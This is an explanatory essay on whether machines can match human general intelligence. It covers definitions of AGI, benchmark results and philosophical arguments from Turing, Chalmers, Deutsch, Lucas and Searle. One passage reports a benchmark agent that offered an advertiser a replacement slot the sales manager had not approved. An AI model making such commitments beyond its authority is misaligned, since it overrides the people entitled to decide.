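# Whether machines can match human general intelligence, and whether human versatility is still needed

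## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

General intelligence is the ability to handle or learn a wide range of tasks, as opposed to skill at one kind of task. People have a good deal of it. For example, a nurse can retrain as a bookkeeper, and can usually improvise in either job when the computers are down. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, although researchers dispute the exact definition. The debate over AGI is about what machines can do, but it tends to overlap with a debate about which work and decisions still require people.

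*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put people and AI agents into the same unfamiliar jobs. An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it send emails and edit files by itself. Each job was in a small simulated company, where a newcomer filled it for a single working day. The newcomer was either an agent or one of 54 professionals. They started with a folder of standing documents and an inbox, and had to work out what needed doing from these and from colleagues who wrote to them.

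The professionals who worked alone met 39.6% of the requirements and met every requirement on only 6.2% of their workdays. The conditions put them at a disadvantage because their simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time, while each step took an agent thirty simulated seconds, however much it read. They explained 286 of their misses, and in 204 of those cases they thought they would, or probably would, have met the requirement in their own job. On the 27 workdays that allow a comparison, the average agent led the professionals (some of whom had an AI assistant) by 26 percentage points on technical requirements. Its lead on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a colleague's confidence, was 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

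One of the seats belongs to the programming director of a television station, on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show. The best agent, running on OpenAI's model Astra 6.2, could rebuild the schedule and tell the right people. In two of its three attempts, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved.

These results fall well short of showing that machines now adapt to a new job better than people do, or that firms cannot manage without human judgement. Each conclusion combines claims that need separate evidence.

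### Five claims

1. A machine could in principle match human general intelligence.
2. Some machine already does.
3. Present methods are enough to get there.
4. Machines that match people work as people do.
5. People remain necessary in work and decisions, whatever the answer to the others.

Some of the claims imply others. If a machine already matches human general intelligence, such a machine is possible, and the methods that produced it were sufficient. Most of the other inferences people draw between the claims are invalid.

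Chess shows that a machine can be possible long before anyone builds it. In a 1957 talk, quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a win that Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* includes in a long series of AI milestones. A champion chess machine was just as possible in principle in 1967, but the hardware and programs were not yet good enough. Knowing that a machine is possible does not show when the hardware and programs it needs will arrive.

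Simon also thought that people would still have work once machines could do what they do. In his most famous forecast, he said that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Many writers date the forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to an essay of 1960. Machines did not become that capable in time. In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. He saw no contradiction, because he thought comparative advantage would determine which work went to people and which to machines.

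Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains the principle with two people, one of whom is better than the other at both management and secretarial work. They can still get more done together if the weaker one does all the secretarial work. To use invented numbers, suppose a firm has a machine that can settle ten management questions or write ten letters in an hour, and a person who can settle one question or write five letters. In the time it takes to write a letter, the machine could settle one question, while the person could settle only a fifth of one. The firm therefore gets more done if the person writes the letters, even though the machine would write them twice as fast.

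The argument needs machine time to be scarce. If the firm can run a second copy of the machine for less than the person's wage, the person's comparative advantage no longer earns a living, and even where the advantage holds it guarantees nothing about pay. So the example blocks an inference without showing that people will in fact stay employed. (The reverse inference fails too: a machine can put typists out of work without being able to do anything except type.)

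The authority to make a decision has little to do with productivity. An agent might understand the television schedule better than the sales manager does, but the manager would still have the authority to approve the replacement slot.

Whether machines work the way people do is a separate question, and some tests of AGI deliberately ignore it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing systems with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including learning, memory and social cognition. They consider only what a system accomplishes, so a system could outperform people on all ten by means that have no counterpart in a brain.

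### From Turing's question to the term AGI

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing asked, "Can machines think?" He thought the everyday meanings of "machine" and "think" were too loose to settle the question, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the more famous version, known as the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025, but the achievement barely made the news, according to Scientific American.

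The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has two origins. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might upset the balance of military power. He meant systems that could replace a human mind in practically any military or industrial operation, but few AI researchers seem to have noticed his use of the phrase.

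A few years later Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". The book appeared in 2007. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the name appealed to researchers who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks, with Deep Blue as the prime example.

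### How the systems work

Nearly all the systems in the current debate are neural networks, which are very large formulas containing adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, engineers feed it an example, measure how far its output is from the one they wanted, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

In pretraining, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next word (strictly, the next word or fragment of a word). The network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. The penalty is close to zero when p is near one and becomes very large as p approaches zero. Grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning all help to predict text, so reducing the penalty over a vast quantity of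 writing stores a good deal of each in the network's weights. The result is a large language model (LLM).

Developers then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks, partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This is easiest when software can check the result, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote.

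An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) points out that ChatGPT does not update its core weights from what users type. This makes an LLM in a new job quite unlike a new employee. Any information it uses about that particular job has to be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

A café in Stockholm illustrates the limit. In April 2026 the AI safety company Andon Labs put Mona, a system running on Google's Gemini, in charge of the café with a budget of $21,000, while human staff did the catering. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Mona secured permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that the menu didn't call for. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs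 suspected, plausibly, that once the record of an order had dropped out of the context window, the system could not tell that it had bought the goods. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café was logging fewer than ten purchases on most days. The AI manager of the company's San Francisco shop had a similar lapse. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written. Andon Labs advertises these businesses as having no human decision-makers, yet they still hire people for the physical tasks, as Fortune (2026) noted.

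Mona is an agent, a model running in a loop. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for a simulated office trainee. A program sends the model the task and the history so far. The model replies with a request to use a tool, perhaps to open a file or message a colleague. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. When the history grows too long, the program replaces it with a summary, and the model loses any detail the summary leaves out unless it looks that detail up again.

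The harness is the software that runs this loop and supplies the tools, memory and instructions. It can change results considerably. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play 20 newly written text games several times. The model Kimi K3 reached an average peak score of 68.5 in a harness that let it review earlier feedback and run calculations, but 54.7 in a bare harness that discarded each attempt before the next. Such scores therefore measure the model and harness together. Burnell and colleagues accept this and recommend testing whole systems, though they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

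The office days and the text games are both benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare systems with one another and with people. A benchmark can mislead if its questions, or similar ones, were in the training text. Mitchell objects to giving LLMs the bar exam because a good score does not show whether a system is repeating its training data or can learn and apply things flexibly. Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private for the same reason.

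That worry rests on the distinction between in-distribution tasks, which resemble the examples a system was trained on, and out-of-distribution tasks, which don't. Mitchell gave Scienceline an example of an out-of-distribution task. Tesla drivers found that the self-driving software braked repeatedly at one spot on a highway, where a billboard showed a police officer holding up a stop sign. The software's training had included nothing much like it, and while a human driver has probably never seen that billboard either, the driver knows what billboards are.

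It is hard to tell whether a task is new to an LLM, because pretraining covers so much text that a task can look new to its designer and still closely resemble something in the data. To address this, Li and colleagues invented games with rules that contradict common sense. In one, working hard does nothing for the player's career, and stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. An agent that does well in that game must at least have learned something during play.

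According to the studies that Barres and colleagues review, the strongest agents as of December 2026 can sustain tasks that take a professional more than a dozen hours, and they approach or beat professionals on technical work. In the games with invented rules, the best agent's average peak score was 80.1, between the top human player's 84.3 and the top three's 79.1. Of the 94 simulated office workdays with three scored attempts, the best agent got 84.0% right at least once and 50.0% right all three times.

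## What "general intelligence" means and whether people have it

An agent that gets half of its simulated office days right on every attempt can clearly do a good deal, but whether it has general intelligence depends on the definition, and researchers disagree on that. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the definitions along two axes. The first is whether an agent must be able to do tasks straight away or be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do.

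### Spearman's g

Psychologists had a definition before there were electronic computers, although, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without it. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a single general factor, g, lay behind all the scores. In the simplest form of his model, a person's score on test j is

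score_j = a_j · g + s_j

Here g is the person's standing on the general factor, a_j is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and s_j is the part specific to that test. When all the quantities are on a common scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their a values. A vocabulary test with a = 0.8 and a puzzle test with a = 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.56. Researchers use factor analysis to estimate g from such correlations.

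The g factor describes how test scores vary together in a population, not how many things a person can do. The correlations could be exactly the same if everyone could learn twice as many trades. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) compares g with physical fitness. People who sprint well also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so a battery of such tests would yield a physical g factor. That wouldn't mean a very fit person could cope with any physical task, such as surviving on Venus. Intelligence tests contain only problems that people can solve, so they can't show which abilities everyone lacks.

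On this definition, success means scoring high relative to the people who took the tests. This measure works badly for machines. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that a collection of special-purpose programs, one for each type of IQ question, could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless for anything else. Testers can safely assume that a human candidate doesn't work this way.

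### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would not depend on people at all. They began with the idea, common to many expert definitions, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
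- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, that answers each action with a new observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

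Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. Test designers mark 58 wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

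An agent that acts at random gets a low score. Deep Blue plays chess superbly but does badly in nearly all other environments, so it ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked in which situations. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and plans accordingly, ranks highest, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would rank. They suspect that a person's score might be unimpressive beside those of some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

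Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and conceded that building a test from the definition is not straightforward.

### Learning efficiency

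Chollet thinks that measuring skill is the wrong approach, because developers can buy it. They can write the answers into a program, or they can train it on unlimited examples. Even a program that only looks up the most similar situation in its records could master any video game, given enough recorded play, and it would still be unable to do anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills:

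I = average over tasks T of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + X)], with the inner sum over curricula C

- ω is the value placed on doing task T well enough, and θ is the level of skill that counts as well enough.
- C is a curriculum, meaning a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the shortest adequate solution that neither the system's starting state nor the shortest program that handles the training perfectly would supply.
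- P stands for priors, the share of the solution already present in the system at the start.
- X is experience, the relevant and new information the system receives in training, again as a share of the solution.

Suppose two systems reach the same level on equally difficult tasks and both start with P = 0.2. If one needs X = 0.2 and the other X = 0.6, the denominators are 0.4 and 0.8, and the faster learner scores twice as high. (These numbers are invented. All three shares depend on lengths of shortest programs, so this formula also resists exact calculation.)

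Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a small example. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Preparing for an uncertain future can therefore take a longer program than past data alone would justify. This is in tension with the preference for simplicity in Legg and Hutter's weights, an appeal to Occam's razor that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects. However, a single three-point example is weak evidence against a principle that concerns averages.

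The disagreement is clearest over a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter would call the machine intelligent if it did well across a huge range of environments, regardless of how it worked. Chollet's formula gives it a score close to zero because the table is all prior knowledge and leaves nothing to generalise.

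Someone has to choose the tasks in Chollet's measure and the value of each. He chooses tasks that matter to people because he thinks these are the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess at present. His ARC puzzles apply this idea.

### People as the yardstick

The remaining definitions compare machines with people directly. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists four levels above "emerging": a competent system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an expert system the 90th, a virtuoso system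 the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone.

The grid sorts systems into narrow and general ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the two.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This includes plumbing as well as programming. Success would be visible in the economy, but the set of valuable jobs keeps changing, and Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody can test a system against an ever-growing list. The definition doesn't require the ability to learn, so a system could qualify even if its developers had to retrain it for every new job.

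Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines and people on ten faculties, giving both the same tests, instructions and tools. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system would get a profile showing what percentage of the sample it beats on each faculty, rather than a single pass mark. The researchers expect that a system below the median on any faculty would struggle with some real tasks, and that one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone.

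Fewer than half of the people in the sample would beat the median on all ten faculties. Only one person in 1,024 would do so if the faculties were unrelated, and half would if they were perfectly correlated. Human abilities correlate, as Spearman found, but imperfectly, so the true share lies in between. A machine that beat the median on all ten would have more even abilities than most people in the sample.

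| Definition | Do or learn | Scope | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's g | Do | Tests designed for people | A high standing among test-takers |
| Legg and Hutter | Do, learning on the way | Every computable environment | High expected reward, above all in simple environments |
| Chollet | Learn | A chosen set, in practice human tasks | New skills from little knowledge and practice |
| *Levels of AGI* | Do, including learning new skills | A wide range of non-physical tasks | A chosen percentile of skilled adults |
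| OpenAI | Do | Economically valuable work | Outperforming people at most of it |
| Burnell and colleagues | Do, with learning as one faculty | Ten human faculties | A strong profile with no serious gap |

### Hard cases

Neither a pocket calculator nor a chess engine has general intelligence on any of these definitions. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Researchers wrongly took a machine's skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence because people have to learn the game, and Chollet points out that learning it takes abilities they could have used on other things. Developers can write a program that plays well without giving it those abilities.

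The term "early chatbot" covers two very different kinds of machine. ELIZA, a 1960s program, used hand-written rules to turn its users' sentences into questions. It impressed the people who used it, but it has no claim to general intelligence. The first chatbots built on large language models are harder to classify. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, calls the first such models barely articulate but general, the reverse of a calculator, which is capable but narrow. *Levels of AGI* calls this combination "emerging AGI", a category that covered the systems of about 2024. These models would score lower on Chollet's formula, because they were trained on so much text beforehand.

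A honeybee learns which colours and scents go with nectar and adjusts when the flowers change, so it would probably score higher than Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's measure. It would fail the tests of Burnell and colleagues. It would also fail to meet OpenAI's definition, even though pollination is valuable work that bees do better than people. Its score under Chollet's formula depends on the scope of tasks, because a bee may learn bee tasks efficiently but can learn hardly any human tasks.

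Severe amnesia is the most difficult case for definitions of general intelligence. Some patients can't form lasting memories of new facts or events, but they still converse, reason and use their old skills, and they can do well on an IQ test. Burnell and colleagues' profile would show very low scores for memory and probably for learning. Chollet's formula would give the patients a lower score for any skill that takes longer to acquire than their memories last. Few people would say that such a patient had no general intelligence, which fits a definition that allows degrees but not one that sets a minimum for every faculty.

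The case is relevant to language models, whose weights normally stay fixed during use. Anyone who denies that they have general intelligence because of their fixed weights alone would have to deny that the patient has it too. A better objection is that the patient once learned a lifetime of skills from far less material than a language model needs.

### Are people general at all?

So far, people have served as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that this is a mistake because it is circular to define generality by what people can do and then hold people up as its model. They add that evolution equipped people for a limited set of problems, and that people can't see their own blind spots.

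Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player of all time. Ordinary computers now play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is not especially hard. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

That is true, but it concerns how well people perform, not how many things they can learn. Carlsen could lose to every chess machine and still be the only player among them able to learn to cook. Chollet has better evidence that human intelligence is narrow. Shown a few points on a map, people quickly find a nearly shortest route through all of them. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and helpless in four. These problems are similar mathematically, but people do far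 worse when the problems stop resembling navigation on the ground.

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for methods of searching for the best solution. The theorems show that all such methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose all sixteen four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, and a learner who has seen 0, 0, 0 must guess the fourth digit. Two sequences begin this way, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so a learner who follows the pattern is right half the time, the same as one who tosses a coin. This is true whatever the first three digits are. Learning works only where the world has some regularity and the learner's assumptions suit it.

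Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, infers that no learner is general except relative to a particular mix of tasks. The inference is sound, but we can learn little about people from it. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem requires weighting all tasks equally, which their own measure does not do. Chollet adds that the tasks that matter in this universe are not equally weighted either. The theorem also applies equally to machines and brains, so it can't show that either is more general.

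Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the more tasks a system with finite energy takes on, the less energy it has for each. This holds for unrelated tasks, but when tasks share a structure, as arithmetic and bookkeeping do, effort spent on one reduces the effort needed for the other.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that no one can excel in all environments at once. But he argued that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that this makes it general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory.

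They reply that people do not have enough time, memory or data. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they doubt, people have limited memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The rejoinder succeeds against Hassabis's argument as stated. A person with unlimited paper and patience could carry out any computer program, but so could a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory, and nobody calls that a general intelligence. Carrying out a program that someone else supplies is also much easier than discovering the program from experience. People are distinguished by how much they learn within their limits, and his argument ignores those limits.

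The "tiny sliver" argument proves less than Goldfeder and colleagues want it to. A table with a yes or no for every possible 300-digit string of zeros and ones would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. No brain or computer could produce more than a vanishing fraction of such tables, and nearly all of them are patternless lists that nobody would want. Every physical system is narrow by this standard, so it doesn't distinguish a person from a thermostat. People can still be far more general than any other known learner at tasks that somebody has a use for. Chollet's position, that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, seems about right. "General", like "tall", is often a relative word, so this position isn't the contradiction in terms that Goldfeder and colleagues call it.

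Because human intelligence has limits, a machine need not be universal to match it. The machine has to cover roughly the range that people cover and learn about as well within it, and experiments can investigate whether it does. Those limits also rule out the argument that machines must fall short because human intelligence is unlimited.

### Which humans, and at what?

Definitions of AGI differ on which people set the "human level." *Levels of AGI* uses skilled adults, Burnell and colleagues use adults who finished secondary school, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, so the same machine could pass by one standard and fail by another. Majumdar objects that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and that nobody has settled on a standard set of tasks, a way to combine the scores or a limit on resources. Ben Goertzel told Musser that the human level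 is "an arbitrary point."

The choice of tasks matters as much. Suppose a definition requires competence at 95% of tasks, and a machine manages 97%. If a little over 5% of the tasks are replaced with ones the machine can't do, it no longer qualifies. Majumdar says arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. People would also stop qualifying if enough of the tasks were replaced with ten-digit multiplication without paper.

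Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect such systems to specialise, and they see no reason why an AI that predicts protein structures should also be able to fold laundry.

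The emphasis on learning speed is useful because it would expose a machine that had many skills built in but learned new ones slowly. But "any task humans can do" is as broad as most definitions of AGI, and it brings back the human baseline they wanted to avoid. They also leave "useful" undefined. Measuring speed also requires a list of tasks, and two systems that learn equally fast may have started with very different amounts of knowledge, a problem Chollet's denominator was meant to solve.

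## Whether any machine could match human intelligence in principle

Human intelligence has limits, so a machine wouldn't need to be able to do everything to match it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such a machine is possible, and some on each side think they can show that they're right.

### Arguments that it is possible

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out what he calls the emulation argument:

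1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. An emulated brain would be at least as intelligent as an average person.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be a machine with human-level intelligence.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact according to laws, as the parts of every organ other than the brain seem to. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He supports premise 2 by claiming that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes, even at the smallest scale. Disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention might stop emulation from happening. Chalmers also says it will be possible "before long", meaning within centuries, but the argument for possibility doesn't need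 a date.

His other argument is from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce it too.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be a machine with human-level intelligence.

Engineers have foresight and evolution did not, so engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. Premise 2 is the weaker one, because evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Its success on Earth tells us little about the odds, since we could only be asking the question on a planet where it succeeded. Even if evolution needed that much luck, intelligence would be hard to produce but still possible.

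The physicist David Deutsch starts from the theory of computation and adds a claim about people. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
2. A person is a finite physical system, so some program would think as a person does.
3. People are universal explainers, meaning that with enough time and memory they could understand anything that can be explained at all.
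4. So there is no further kind of mind beyond the kind that people have and a computer could run.

Strictly speaking, Premise 1 is about a quantum computer, since an ordinary computer can't simulate quantum systems perfectly. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes Deutsch as saying he proved the premise in the 1980s, while his critics call it a conjecture about physics. Any such proof has to start from quantum theory, so it applies to brains only as far as quantum theory does.

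Deutsch (2019) uses "thinking" to mean only processes that create explanatory knowledge. He holds that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must create it in fundamentally the same way, and he would call them all people. In his view, an artificial person might think faster or remember more, but it would have no explanations that other people could never understand.

An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether people who can't explain quantum computing refute premise 3. Deutsch answered that brain damage can be a hardware fault, but that when a large part of the population can't do something, the cause must be software. This makes premise 3 hard to test, because he can blame almost any failure on missing software. The premise also depends on extra time and memory that people don't have, a weakness it shares with Hassabis's reply to LeCun. However, the first two premises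 alone imply that a machine could match people. Premise 3 matters only to whether a machine could surpass people in kind.

Deutsch doesn't think AGI is close just because it is possible. The subtitle of his essay *Creative blocks* claims that the laws of physics imply that AI must be possible, but in the essay he argues that nobody can specify what is special about human brains in the way programmers specify other functions. *Knowledge Creation and AI*, a summary of one of his talks from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists among his points that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

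### What the objections would rule out

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining way to reject the emulation argument is to deny its premise that the brain is a mechanical system. People who deny this usually argue that the mind is non-physical and acts on the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects the brain in ways nobody could emulate.

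Most of the other objectors accept that the brain is physical. Landgrebe and Smith do, but they argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that mathematics can't model a system as complex as a person. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that cognition may be computation, but they offer a proof that engineers can't feasibly reproduce it with systems that learn from data.

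"Machines can't do it" can mean several things, and this section uses three of them. A task is impossible for computers if no program could do it, however long it ran. It is impossible to learn from data if a suitable program exists but no training method could feasibly find it from examples. It is too expensive if a method would work but nobody can afford it, though that may change as technology improves. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts the arguments against language models into five types and finds that a surprising number concern what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data.

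| Objection | What it denies | What it would rule out if it were sound |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose, from Gödel's theorem | That a computer could emulate the brain | Any computer program that matches human mathematicians |
| Searle's Chinese room | That an emulation would have a mind | Understanding that comes from running a program, but no level of performance |
| Dreyfus on skill | That a brain follows rules a programmer could write | Intelligence made of hand-written rules |
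| Landgrebe and Smith | That anyone could model a brain well enough | Any computer program with human-level intelligence |
| van Rooij and colleagues | That engineers can get there in practice | Learning human-like behaviour from data in a feasible time |

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that people are more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could list everything that follows from them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved.

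He did it by constructing an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

Lucas's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If a computer program could reproduce a person's mathematical reasoning, the person's conclusions would be the theorems of some formal system.
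2. If that system is consistent, it can't prove its own sentence G.
3. The person can see that G is true.
4. So no program reproduces the person's reasoning.

The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove this too. To assert G itself, the person must know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about human reasoning. There is some evidence that human reasoning is inconsistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built his life's work on axioms that seemed obvious to him, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that they led to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people were such systems, they couldn't prove their own consistency either, and they seem unable to.

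There are also sentences much like G that a particular person cannot consistently assert. One example is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can assert it without difficulty, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas.

Chalmers has another reply, which works even if the argument is sound. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that they are mechanical. If so, engineers could perhaps build a machine that uses the same processes, though it wouldn't be a computer in the ordinary sense.

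*Paradigms for computation* treats the growing skill of computers at mathematics as a sign that Lucas and Penrose were wrong, though not yet as a refutation. Their argument allows a machine to prove any number of theorems, as long as it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. But mathematicians hardly ever need such a sentence, so a machine could fail to prove it and still do nearly all of their work.

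### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle argued that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back, and the people outside read them as fluent answers. The person still doesn't understand any Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this person does.

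A common answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room, and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders say that the memorised program would be a second system inside the person's head, which could understand Chinese even if the person did not. Philosophers still disagree about this.

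The dispute over understanding matters less to whether machines could match human abilities, because Searle grants that the answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour for the purpose of his argument, and points out that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. (He also thinks a copy of the brain's internal computational structure would understand.) The definitions of Legg and Hutter, OpenAI, and Burnell and colleagues are also based on performance, so a machine could satisfy them without understanding in Searle's sense.

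Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't support the prediction, which some people draw from it, that machines will fail in new situations because they don't understand what they are doing. The argument assumes that the room passes as fluent in Chinese, which requires its rulebook to handle new questions as well as a Chinese speaker would. Only tests on unfamiliar tasks can settle the prediction.

### Skill without rules

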